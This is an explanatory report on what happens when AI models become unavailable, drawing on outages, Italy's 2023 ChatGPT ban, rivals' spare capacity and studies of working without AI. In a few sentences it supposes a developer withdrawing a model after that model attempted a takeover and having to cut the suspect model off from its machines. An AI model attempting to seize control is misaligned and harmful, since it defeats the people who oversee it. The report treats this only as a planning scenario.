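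Some work loses its value if it is delayed. On November 16 a fault stopped Claude from joining new video calls in Claude Meetings, a feature Anthropic was still testing. The calls could go ahead without Claude, but it couldn't join them once they had ended. A programmer who loses a coding assistant for an hour can usually write the same code later, but an investor who wanted to react to an announcement before everyone else has lost the opportunity.

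Customer service falls somewhere in between. The Verint system described earlier handles 5.3 million chats a month, or about 7,300 an hour. A three-hour failure of its model would affect around 22,000 chats if they arrived evenly over the day. But the system mostly helps staff answer questions, so counting all 22,000 chats as lost would greatly exaggerate the damage. Staff could still answer without it, though probably more slowly and with more mistakes, and some customers would give up.

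A business that estimates its losses from an outage by multiplying its hourly revenue by the hours of downtime assumes that all its work stopped and that none of it was done later. To make a convincing claim, it would need to compare its sales or finished work with a normal period, include the days after the outage, and subtract whatever it caught up on. Providers' status pages record which products failed and for how long, but not what customers lost.

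### From an outage of hours to a withdrawal of weeks

Businesses can often cope with a short outage by letting work pile up. Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 questions a day, and its staff can answer 1,100 a day with AI and 700 without it. After a six-hour outage, 75 questions are waiting. The staff clear them within a day, and no customer waits much longer than two hours for an answer.

If the AI disappears for 20 days, the same desk falls behind by 300 questions a day and ends up with 6,000 waiting. After the AI returns, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 100 a day, so they need another 60 days to catch up. A customer who writes on the last day of the withdrawal waits more than five days for a reply. In practice many customers would give up or go elsewhere long before then, and the desk would lose work it had at first only postponed.

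During a long withdrawal, the desk could also hire temporary staff, stop answering minor questions or, like the translation firm, pay to move to another model. The first day's loss is therefore a poor estimate of the average daily loss over a month. A single day may also be too short to show how activity responds. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, finds that software releases fell among some programmers in the first two business days.

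Frequent outages give customers a reason to prepare. Chu and colleagues advise users to expect failures at least once a month and to treat them as part of normal operations. For very short failures, they suggest storing earlier results locally. They also found no link between outages at different providers up to August 2024, so a second provider looked like a good backup. However, stored results soon go out of date, and a backup model that can handle an afternoon's work may be too expensive or unreliable to use for a month.

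If a developer suspended a model after a takeover attempt and couldn't say when it would return, users would have less reason to wait than they do in an outage. More of them would look for a substitute on the first day, and the developer's rivals could gain many new customers within hours. These users would have no time to prepare, unlike people who plan a period without AI.

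## What did Italy's month without ChatGPT do?

Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023 after its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in the country. Software developers there probably produced slightly less, but two studies reach opposite conclusions about the least experienced developers. Some Italian companies' share prices also lagged, and a month of lost work could not explain the full gap.

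### The order and the ways round it

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for four days because a fault had let users see other people's chat histories and personal information. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Italian authority, the Garante, issued its order on March 30 and published a statement about it the next day. The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report how it was complying and threatened a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide sales. Its main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.

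OpenAI responded on March 31 by blocking ChatGPT for internet addresses in Italy. Users had no warning. Most observers expected the service to return, but nobody could give a date. OpenAI restored access on April 28, after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for users to object to their data being used in training.

People could get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, estimate that the ban raised Google searches in Italy about VPNs by 52 points on a 100-point scale on its first Monday, and by an average of 21 points over that working week. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. These figures don't show how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Many employers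 prohibit both tools, so the block was probably more effective in large companies than at home.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working, but it cost money and could then only complete code. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were also accessible, but this seems to be a mistake. Google launched Bard in the European Union in July 2023, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) dates Claude's European release to May 2024. Most people who obeyed the block therefore had to rely on search engines, colleagues and their own knowledge.

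They were probably better prepared for that than people would be now, because ChatGPT had been public for only four months. It had about 100 million weekly users worldwide in November 2023, compared with around 700 million in August 2025.

### Fewer software releases for two days

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper on the ban, examines releases, or packaged versions of software that other people can download, by over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. On an average day, 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release. On the first two business days of the ban, the chance that those in Italy published one fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about half.

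Over the next three business days the release rate was close to normal but didn't rise above it, so there is no sign that developers caught up on the missing releases that week. The economists suggest that people had lost time looking for ways round the block. If so, the drop mostly measures the time lost to switching, and is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT helped people once they had it.

The result could easily be chance. The economists tested four measures of activity, each among users with an organisation and users without one, and only this drop was statistically significant. Their 2024 paper replaces this one and uses a larger sample and broader measures of output.

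### Did inexperienced developers do better or worse?

Kreitmeir and Raschky found in 2024 that the ban had no significant effect on developers' overall output. Less experienced developers seemed to produce more without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues, who followed developers for much longer, found that total output fell by 6.4% and that the newest developers suffered most.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
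|---|---|---|
| Sample | 36,358 GitHub users | 88,022 GitHub users |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Who counts as inexperienced | Accounts opened in 2017 or later, about half the sample | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Main measure of output | Whether a person produced anything that day | Number of code changes, pull requests and new projects per week |
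| Period | Four working days before and four after the ban began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Change for inexperienced developers | Up about 8% | Down 15.2% |
| Change for experienced developers | No significant change in output | No significant change in output |

During the ban, developers with mid-length experience produced 5% less. This drop was not statistically significant, but the interval runs from an 11% fall to a 1% rise, so they may well have lost output too. The number of new programming languages they took up fell by 15.2% (95% interval roughly 8% to 22%, calculated from the published standard error), so the ban may have slowed their learning.

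In the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, the newest developers were still producing 8.5% less than before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues see this as a lasting disruption to work, perhaps because the developers had relied too heavily on the tool. But the result is significant only at the 10% level, and the three experience groups no longer differed significantly from one another in those weeks.

Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute their opposite result to the poor quality of ChatGPT's answers in early 2023. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Beginners would find such errors hardest to spot, so losing the tool could save them time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also consider whether ChatGPT was simply a distraction.

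The rise in output they found is uncertain, because it was significant only at the 10% level and not at all once they corrected for testing many outcomes. A larger rise in the merging of pull requests remained significant after the correction, and they treat it as a sign of better quality. But this measure averaged only 2.6%, which suggests that it counts every day without a merge as zero. If so, it could have risen because people submitted or finished more work, even if the work was no better. The time between inexperienced developers' first and last recorded actions each day also grew by about eight minutes, so some of them may have worked longer hours to make up for losing ChatGPT.

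### What could explain the disagreement?

The two definitions of experience overlap too much to explain the gap on their own. The newest quarter of accounts should make up roughly half of Kreitmeir and Raschky's inexperienced group. If that half produced 15% less and the whole group produced 8% more, the other half must have produced about 31% more. Nothing in the results of Bonabi and colleagues suggests such a jump among developers with mid-length experience.

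How the studies measured output may matter more. A person who makes one small change on each of four days, instead of 20 changes on one day, is active more often but produces less. Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted actions and still found a rise, but they used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very active people. Bonabi and colleagues' method gives those people much more influence. Both results could be right if a few prolific newcomers wrote far less code while many others did slightly more.

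Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to capture the effects on software development, which moves through cycles of design, coding and testing. That explanation fits poorly with their own estimate that output across all developers fell by 8.7% in the first week alone, almost the same days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. Bonabi and colleagues don't report the first week separately for newcomers.

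Their weeks include weekends, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky looked only at Monday to Thursday. If many newcomers are students or hobbyists who code at weekends, the shorter study would miss much of their work. It also seems to include only people who were active on GitHub during its eight days, so it would contain fewer occasional users.

The choice of comparison countries probably isn't the main reason. Both studies use France, and Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each of their three countries in turn. Bonabi and colleagues also matched Italian developers with foreign ones who had similar profiles and past activity, which makes their comparison more convincing, though both studies already measure each developer against their own record.

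However, the longer study's estimate depends on which weeks before the ban are used as the baseline. Relative to the comparison group, Italian developers' output was about 6% higher in early February than just before the ban. This difference was not statistically significant, but it is as large as the main result. Averaging the published weekly figures gives a fall of about 4% during the ban if the baseline is the last four weeks before it, instead of 6.4% if it is all eight.

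The timing of the drop in output during the ban is also odd. Compared with the week before the ban, output was down by 7.9% in the first week, 2.9% in the second, 0.7% in the third and 7.4% in the fourth. People finding ways round the block could explain the recovery, but not the second drop. The fourth week contained an Italian public holiday on a Tuesday, when many people also take the Monday off. The researchers adjusted for the number of official working days, which would not capture the Monday.

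A small overall loss of output seems more likely than none, and the longer study is better evidence of what a month without ChatGPT does. The 15.2% figure for newcomers is much less certain. Applying both methods to the same developers would show which of the differences matters.

### How circumvention hides the loss

Neither study could see who used ChatGPT or who got round the block. As with share trading during outages, a small average fall can hide a larger one among the people affected. If only those who lost access changed their output, then

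$$\text{average fall} = \text{share who used ChatGPT} \times \text{share of them who stayed blocked} \times \text{fall in their output}$$

If half of the newcomers used ChatGPT and a third of those users got round the block, only a third of newcomers lost access. An average fall of 15.2% would then mean that those who lost access produced about 46% less, which is a very large effect for a tool that nobody had used for more than four months. Either use was already very widespread among newcomers or the estimate is too high. Under the same assumptions, the overall fall of 6.4% would mean a more believable fall of 19% among everyone who lost access.

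Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out a large effect from VPNs by looking at the first week separately, assuming that few people would have set one up by then. But search interest in VPNs jumped on the first working day and faded over the next three, which suggests the opposite, so their check can't show that circumvention was unimportant.

They also checked whether developers had switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written entirely in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects using only other languages. They regard these figures as similar, and the difference is well within the margin of error. But a smaller drop in the supported languages is what one would expect if Copilot had made up for some of the loss.

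### Why share prices moved more than output

Bertomeu and colleagues compared 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar companies in the rest of the European Union and the United Kingdom. They classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services, where language models can help with many tasks, as highly exposed to generative AI. They left out finance, which is also highly exposed, partly because of turmoil among European banks that spring.

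During the ban, the exposed Italian companies' shares did about 9% worse against those of less exposed ones than the same comparison abroad would predict. In Italy, exposed companies lagged less exposed ones by roughly 4%, while in the other countries they gained 4.7% on them. About half of the 9% is therefore a gain that the Italian companies are assumed to have missed.

A month of disruption could not justify even the 4%. If a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, one month's profit is about 0.4% of its value. Its shares should fall by only that much if it earns nothing for a month and then recovers completely.

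Share prices also reflect what investors expect to happen later. In April 2023 they didn't know how long the ban would last, whether other European regulators would copy it or whether companies using AI would face new legal risks. France, Spain and Germany announced investigations that month. If investors saw a 30% chance of a lasting ban that would cut a company's profits by 30%, the company's value would fall by 9% before the ban had disrupted any of its work. Shares in Expert.AI, which sold AI-based data analysis, fell by about 8% on the day the ban was announced. Its customers might have worried about the legal risks of its products even if its own staff never used ChatGPT.

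The exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained worried about regulation. This is plausible, but the shares might also have stayed down because something unrelated to ChatGPT had caused the fall. Only about 1.5 points of the 5.5-point gap between exposed and less exposed Italian companies opened up in the first three days, so other news could have contributed to the rest over the next several weeks.

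The researchers checked whether exposed companies were simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy. They found no similar fall in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt. But the main comparison depends on two industries in one country during one month. Companies in the same industry tend to rise and fall together, so these 228 provide much less independent evidence than 228 unrelated companies would.

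The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. Relative to the comparison abroad, smaller and newer companies did about 7% worse than larger and older ones, which may mean ChatGPT had been helping them catch up. If so, the ban protected some established firms and hurt their challengers, and these effects could partly cancel out in the national figures.

The study's results on financial analysts come closer to measuring work. Analysts based in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast during the ban than analysts elsewhere who covered the same Italian companies. Both groups were following the same company news, so it can't explain the difference. But Italian holidays in April could explain part of it, and the sample contained only 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy.

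### Losing the leading service when little could replace it

The best estimate is that Italian developers, who had fewer substitutes than Fable 5's users, lost a few percent of their output on average, and that those who had used ChatGPT and stayed blocked lost more. None of the studies found that work came close to stopping. However, all the developers had been working without ChatGPT only months earlier, and it is uncertain how well people could work without it after relying on it for years.

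The figures can't simply be scaled up by the growth in ChatGPT's users. As with share trading, people may now rely on AI more, but they also have several good alternatives to ChatGPT.

The ban was also limited to one country. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained within days that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. Some of the fall in share prices may reflect that fear, which would not apply if every country lost the service at once. But Italians could use a VPN only because ChatGPT was still running elsewhere, so a VPN would not help if a developer switched a model off worldwide.

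## Could rival models take the load?

If a small AI provider disappeared, its rivals could probably absorb its customers quickly, but they are unlikely to have enough spare computing capacity to replace the largest providers. Software can redirect a request to another company's model in seconds, though the answers may be worse. The backup can also fail. On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all broke down.

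### How software switches providers

A company that wants a backup can use a gateway, a program that receives every request from the company's software and chooses which provider to send it to. Suppose a shop's customer-service software normally uses Claude. If Claude returns an error or takes too long, the gateway may retry once or twice and then send the customer's question to one of OpenAI's models. The two APIs expect different formats, so the gateway moves the shop's standing instructions to the right place, converts any tool descriptions, and removes settings the new model would reject. It then converts the answer back into the format the shop's software expects.

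Developers usually decide in advance which models are good enough to replace each other for a given task. PulseAugur's *AI Outages Highlight Need for Multi-Provider Gateway Architecture* (2026) describes gateways that choose a replacement from these models and send less work to providers that seem to be having problems. For urgent requests, a gateway can also send the same request to two providers at once and use whichever answer arrives first. This doubles the number of requests, so it would worsen a shortage if thousands of companies did it after a large provider disappeared. Repeated retries would have a similar effect.

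A gateway can easily detect an error message but may miss a bad answer. If the shop tuned its prompts for Claude, another model may handle them incorrectly, and the gateway will pass the result on to the customer. The gateway can resend the text of a conversation but can't move a fine-tuned model or files stored with the old provider. If an AI agent was halfway through a task, its replacement may repeat a step, such as issuing a refund twice. A bank or hospital may also need to approve the second provider before sending it any data. The company therefore has to do most of the work of a migration before anything fails, and do it again whenever either model is retired.

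For short outages, that work could greatly reduce downtime. If Claude's API and OpenAI's failed independently, their uptimes in early September 2026 imply that both would be down at once for less than two minutes a year, compared with about 44 hours a year for Claude's alone. The true overlap is probably longer, because providers share some suppliers and tend to fail during working hours.

### How readily do people move?

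Most users stay with their provider when it offers them another model, as they did in Kim's study of migrations and during the suspension of Fable 5. Those choices are weak evidence of what users would do if the provider had no other model to offer.

Over longer periods, usage does shift between companies. Briefly's *These users now prefer Gemini over ChatGPT* cites estimates from the web traffic firm Similarweb that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot sites fell from about 87% to 74% in a year, while the share of Google's Gemini doubled to 12.9%. Some of this change may come from new users choosing Gemini rather than existing users leaving ChatGPT. The figures also don't count people who use Gemini inside Google's other products.

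People can switch much faster when they have a reason. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions after OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on US defence networks. Claude rose to the top of the app stores. According to AI Productivity, a trade site, Anthropic reported record daily sign-ups and said its paid subscribers had more than doubled that year. Many of these new users may also have kept using ChatGPT.

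Outages also make people look for alternatives. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reports that searches for the Chinese model DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95% when ChatGPT failed on June 10, 2025. But searches don't show that anyone switched chatbots, and the figures are questionable. In Digital Journal, the head of a QR code company cites the same percentages, alongside increases for Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that were only projections.

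It is harder to tell how many businesses could switch today. Ticong (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that businesses increasingly rely on several AI providers as a fallback. But a company that pays two providers may not have a tested backup. It may use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for office work without being able to swap them. Even Cursor, which offers a wide choice of models, had problems on September 3 that it blamed on the failures of Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

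### How much extra work would rivals face?

Suppose a provider that serves a share *s* of all demand disappears and all its customers move to rivals. The rivals' load rises from 1 − *s* to 1, which is an increase of

$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If the provider handled 40 of every 100 requests, its rivals' load would rise from 60 requests to 100, an increase of 67%. They could handle this only if they had been using no more than 60% of their capacity at the busiest time of day. In general, if the provider's share of requests is *s*, rivals can take over all the work only if they were using no more than 1 − *s* of their capacity.

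| Share of demand that disappears | Extra load on rivals | Most capacity that rivals can already be using |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 40% | 67% | 60% |
| 74% (ChatGPT's share of web visits in Similarweb's figures) | 285% | 26% |

Some users would wait or work without AI, which would reduce the load. If only half the customers of the provider with a 40% share looked for a replacement, rivals would need 33% more capacity. But those customers probably wouldn't spread evenly across rivals. If they all went to one rival with a 20% share, its load would double.

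A provider's share of web visits can also be a poor guide to how much computing power its users need. An agent writing software for an hour can use far more than a chatbot answering a request for a recipe. A provider with many programmers among its customers could therefore be harder to replace than you would expect from its web traffic.

### How much spare capacity is there?

In September 2026, OpenAI could not keep up with demand for its own new model, even though no large rival had disappeared. It stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan on September 10, a week after launching GPT-6 Astra (Osmonbekov, 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). OpenAI's head of product said that this plan put the most strain on its systems and that he had never seen such demand. Existing subscribers kept their access. OpenAI had also paused sign-ups in November 2023, when its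 paid plan cost $20 a month.

OpenAI was still accepting customers on cheaper plans during the pause, so it had some room left. Astra can also use up a subscriber's allowance faster than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In an emergency, a provider could serve more people by giving them a smaller model or tighter limits. But their fallback would then be worse than the rival's best model, so tests comparing the best models would understate their loss.

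Anthropic seems to have had similar trouble. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* suggests that the influx of users during the QuitGPT campaign may have contributed to an outage at the time. The Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India*, about a three-hour outage on August 24, reports that Anthropic has attributed some earlier failures to demand exceeding its computing capacity. If a boycott of ChatGPT was enough to overload Claude, the loss of ChatGPT would probably overload it much more.

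New capacity takes months to build. OpenAI's available computing power roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. At that rate, a provider would need five or six months to grow by 67%, while demand from its existing customers would probably grow too.

Withdrawing a model would leave its developer's chips working, however, and another company could rent them to run its own model. Rivals already make such deals. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Developers could also move chips from training to serving customers, especially if a takeover attempt had led them to pause training. How quickly they could do either is uncertain. They would have to agree on terms, install and test the software, and make sure the suspect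 model could no longer access the machines.

A rival with plenty of idle chips could still turn new customers away if its login system could not handle them. On July 19, 2026, some ChatGPT users could not load or continue conversations for almost an hour because maintenance had reduced the capacity of an internal identity service in one region, according to OpenAI. Five days earlier, a configuration change had sent too much traffic to a small part of OpenAI's available capacity, and the overload stopped some users from signing in for about 40 minutes, OpenAI said.

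### Three services fail in one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude began having errors at about 6:23 a.m. Pacific time, and Grok began having them seven minutes later. ChatGPT followed more than an hour after that.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
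| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 or 9:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Google announced no outage |

The two end times for ChatGPT measure different things. OpenAI said it had applied a fix for the routing error at around 8:17, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI's status page later recorded another period of errors. OpenAI's log, as reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows a single incident that lasted almost two hours and ended at 9:55.

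The three services were therefore all disrupted at once for between 34 and 93 minutes. The worst of the overlap probably lasted close to 34 minutes, because Anthropic had restored all its models except Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 by 8:25, according to the updates in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). OpenAI listed 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex as affected. It did not list its API, so a company whose gateway switched from Claude to that API may have been able to keep working. People who switched between the chat apps found both broken.

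Counts of user reports conflict on which service did worst. Downdetector received over 340,000 reports about ChatGPT worldwide, according to IBTimes Australia, and Downdetector's US counts peaked about 25 times higher for ChatGPT than for Claude. But Pulsetic, which monitors websites, recorded a peak of only 11 reports an hour for ChatGPT, while its *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) lists 185 an hour for Claude. The most likely reason is that the two trackers have different users.

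### Why did they fail together?

A shared data centre could explain the failures of Claude and Grok, which began seven minutes apart. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes SpaceXAI's apology to its "impacted compute partners". IsDown's automated summary of the incident describes Claude's errors as "Overloaded" messages, which users might see if Anthropic had suddenly lost some of its servers.

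However, SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and Anthropic did not name an outside supplier. Claude also recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, though Anthropic could have moved its work to other data centres. A shared failure in Memphis seems more likely than not for these two services, but it would not explain ChatGPT's outage.

Some users suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this explanation, and heavy traffic can make a routing error more harmful. But ChatGPT may be too large for the extra traffic to have mattered much. In Similarweb's older figures, all chatbots other than ChatGPT and Gemini received about 13% of visits. Even if all those visitors had moved to ChatGPT, its traffic would have risen by only 18%. Programmers moving from Claude to Codex could still have added a disproportionate amount of work,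 so the explanation remains possible.

Displaced users could more easily overwhelm a small service. When ChatGPT and Claude failed on the same day in June 2024, the AI search service Perplexity also went down and displayed a message that it was over capacity, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown*. The timing of reports on September 3 hints that people may also have tried Claude and Gemini because ChatGPT was down. US reports about Claude peaked at 7:56, just after ChatGPT's errors began but long after Claude's own, and reports about Gemini peaked at 8:03, according to the Romanian news site Gândul. News coverage could also have raised the counts.

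Coincidence is the remaining explanation, and it is more plausible if only two independent failures had to overlap: ChatGPT's and the one in Memphis. Suppose that ChatGPT's 8 hours of downtime in the 90 days to early September came as four two-hour failures, and the Claude app's 13 hours as four failures of about three hours, all falling at random. The expected number of overlaps in 90 days would be

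$$\frac{4 \times 4 \times (2+3)}{90 \times 24} \approx 0.04$$

That is about one overlap every seven years, or roughly one every year and a half if all the failures fell within the same 40 working hours each week. An overlap like the one between ChatGPT and Claude is therefore unusual, but it could have happened without a common cause.

Smaller incidents often overlap. IsDown (2026) counted about 282 hours of incidents at Anthropic and 80 at OpenAI in February 2026. If neither company had more than one incident open at a time, and the two companies' incidents were unrelated, both companies would have had incidents open simultaneously for about 34 hours that month. PulseAugur reports simultaneous outages of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok on June 2, 2026. If those were as serious as September's, coincidence is a less likely explanation.

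The companies' internal records could settle most of this. If Anthropic's errors came mainly from requests it had sent to Memphis, the shared data centre was the cause. If ChatGPT's traffic rose well above normal for a Thursday between 6:23 and 7:43, especially from people who also used Claude, displaced users probably contributed. Gateway operators could check whether their software was redirecting large numbers of requests to OpenAI. If ChatGPT's traffic was normal and its routing error came from a change OpenAI had made itself, coincidence would be the best explanation.

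### When providers share a supplier

Two outages in autumn 2025 could be traced more clearly to infrastructure that many services shared. On October 20, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted many websites and apps, including Perplexity. On November 18, a failure at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude. According to The Debrief, Cloudflare, which serves around a fifth of the world's web traffic, first reported a spike in unusual traffic but later traced the failure to a faulty file that its own systems had produced.

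On September 3, Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally, and AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime. These reports make a failure at one of those companies unlikely, although CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the chatbots might share a dependency that doesn't appear on public status pages.

A supplier can also interfere with recovery. On July 23, 2026, failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API. OpenAI said service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic, caused a second wave of errors. The disruption lasted almost seven hours. A sudden rush of customers from a withdrawn model could conceivably trigger similar defences at a rival.

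Financial regulators have started to treat the lack of substitutes as a risk in itself. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that dependence on a few AI providers could threaten the financial system, particularly if firms could not switch quickly to another one. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to have exit strategies for technology services that support their critical functions. The strategies must identify alternatives and include plans for moving the work to another supplier or in-house.

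Such a plan may work well if only one bank is leaving its supplier. But if 50 banks name the same rival as their alternative, each plan can look sound to the bank that wrote it, even though the rival has room for only ten. Regulators would have to add up the demand from all the plans and compare it with the capacity the rival has set aside. A bank could protect itself by reserving capacity, but it would have to pay for computing power it might never use.

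## Can people still do the work without AI?

If rival models lack the capacity for displaced users, or if every provider is offline, people have to do the work themselves. Most can probably still do what they learned before they had AI, but more slowly. The evidence on whether relying on AI makes their unaided work worse is mixed. A bigger problem may be that an organisation's remaining staff never learned to do some of the work, or are too few to do it.

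### Slower, less skilled or unwilling?

Suppose an insurance clerk wrote 10 letters a day before she had AI and now writes 16 with it. If she loses the AI and goes back to writing 10, she has lost no skill. If she can manage only 8, her skill has declined, and her output falls by eight letters a day instead of six. If she could still write 10 but leaves half of them until the AI returns, she is able to do the work without it but unwilling to do all of it.

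An employer can estimate how much losing an AI tool will slow people down from how much the tool normally helps them. A loss of skill is easier to miss, because an employer who relied on records from before people had AI would overestimate what they can produce now. Reluctance to work without AI may fade once people learn that it will be gone for months.

To tell whether people have lost skill, researchers need to compare their unaided work today with their work before they used AI, or with the work of similar people who never had it. Comparing their work with and without AI today can't show a loss of skill, because a wide gap could also mean that the tool is very good.

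### Four days without a language model

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ten people in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. All of them used the models often, and the researchers had screened them for dependence. Whenever participants felt the urge to use a model, they recorded in a diary the prompt they would have typed, how they felt and how they would do the task instead. They averaged five entries a day, which was the required minimum, so the number of entries doesn't show how often they missed the models. The researchers then interviewed each participant for about an hour.

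Participants had a lot of trouble searching for information. They found it tiring to think of keywords and try again when a search failed. The DJ spent so long looking up equipment that it no longer seemed worth the time. One student gave up organising information, which she would usually have left to a model, and another put tasks off until the study ended. The English teacher was nervous about how long it took to find materials, and had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime.

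Participants adapted partly by lowering their standards. One stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Many had avoided asking other people for help because they feared being a burden, but some who now asked found it more useful than asking a model. With less time, participants also had to decide which tasks mattered most. Some said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

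All ten participants thought using language models had held back their skills. The junior developer, who was used to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it, said he couldn't catch a bug. But nobody tested their skills, before or after. Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as a sign that people have organised their work around instant help, not as proof of lost ability.

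The study supports the claims that people feel slower without AI and would rather not work without it. It can't show how much output fell, and ten people chosen because they depended on AI don't represent workers in general. They also knew the models would be back within days, so they could postpone tasks with little consequence.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has had trouble finding programmers who will work without AI. In an early 2025 study, it found that AI tools made experienced developers take 19% longer to finish a task (95% interval 2% to 39%). It began another study in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers. The developers listed tasks from their own software projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

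METR (2026) reports that the ten developers from the first study now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). At face value, the returning developers needed about 22% longer without AI, but neither group's result is statistically significant.

METR believes the true time savings are probably larger, because the experiment missed some of the people and tasks that benefit most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another didn't complete any of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

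This is good evidence that many developers would rather not work without AI, but weak evidence about whether they still can. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. A developer who turns down $50 an hour might behave differently if their whole salary depended on working without AI. METR also warns that developers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable, so some may be avoiding a slowdown that is smaller than they expect.

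The change between METR's two studies doesn't show a loss of skill either. The returning developers' results could have changed because the tools improved, their unaided work got slower, or both.

Studies that ask for volunteers may miss the people who would cope worst. One of the students in Korea said she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

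### Do doctors miss more after using AI?

A study of Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, provides more direct evidence of lost skill. In late 2021, four clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. The tool recognises images and is not a language model. The clinics switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

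*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

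The patients in the later period included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that other differences between the patients may remain, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal changes could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these are rare enough that the study could have missed a decline.

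A newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

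| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

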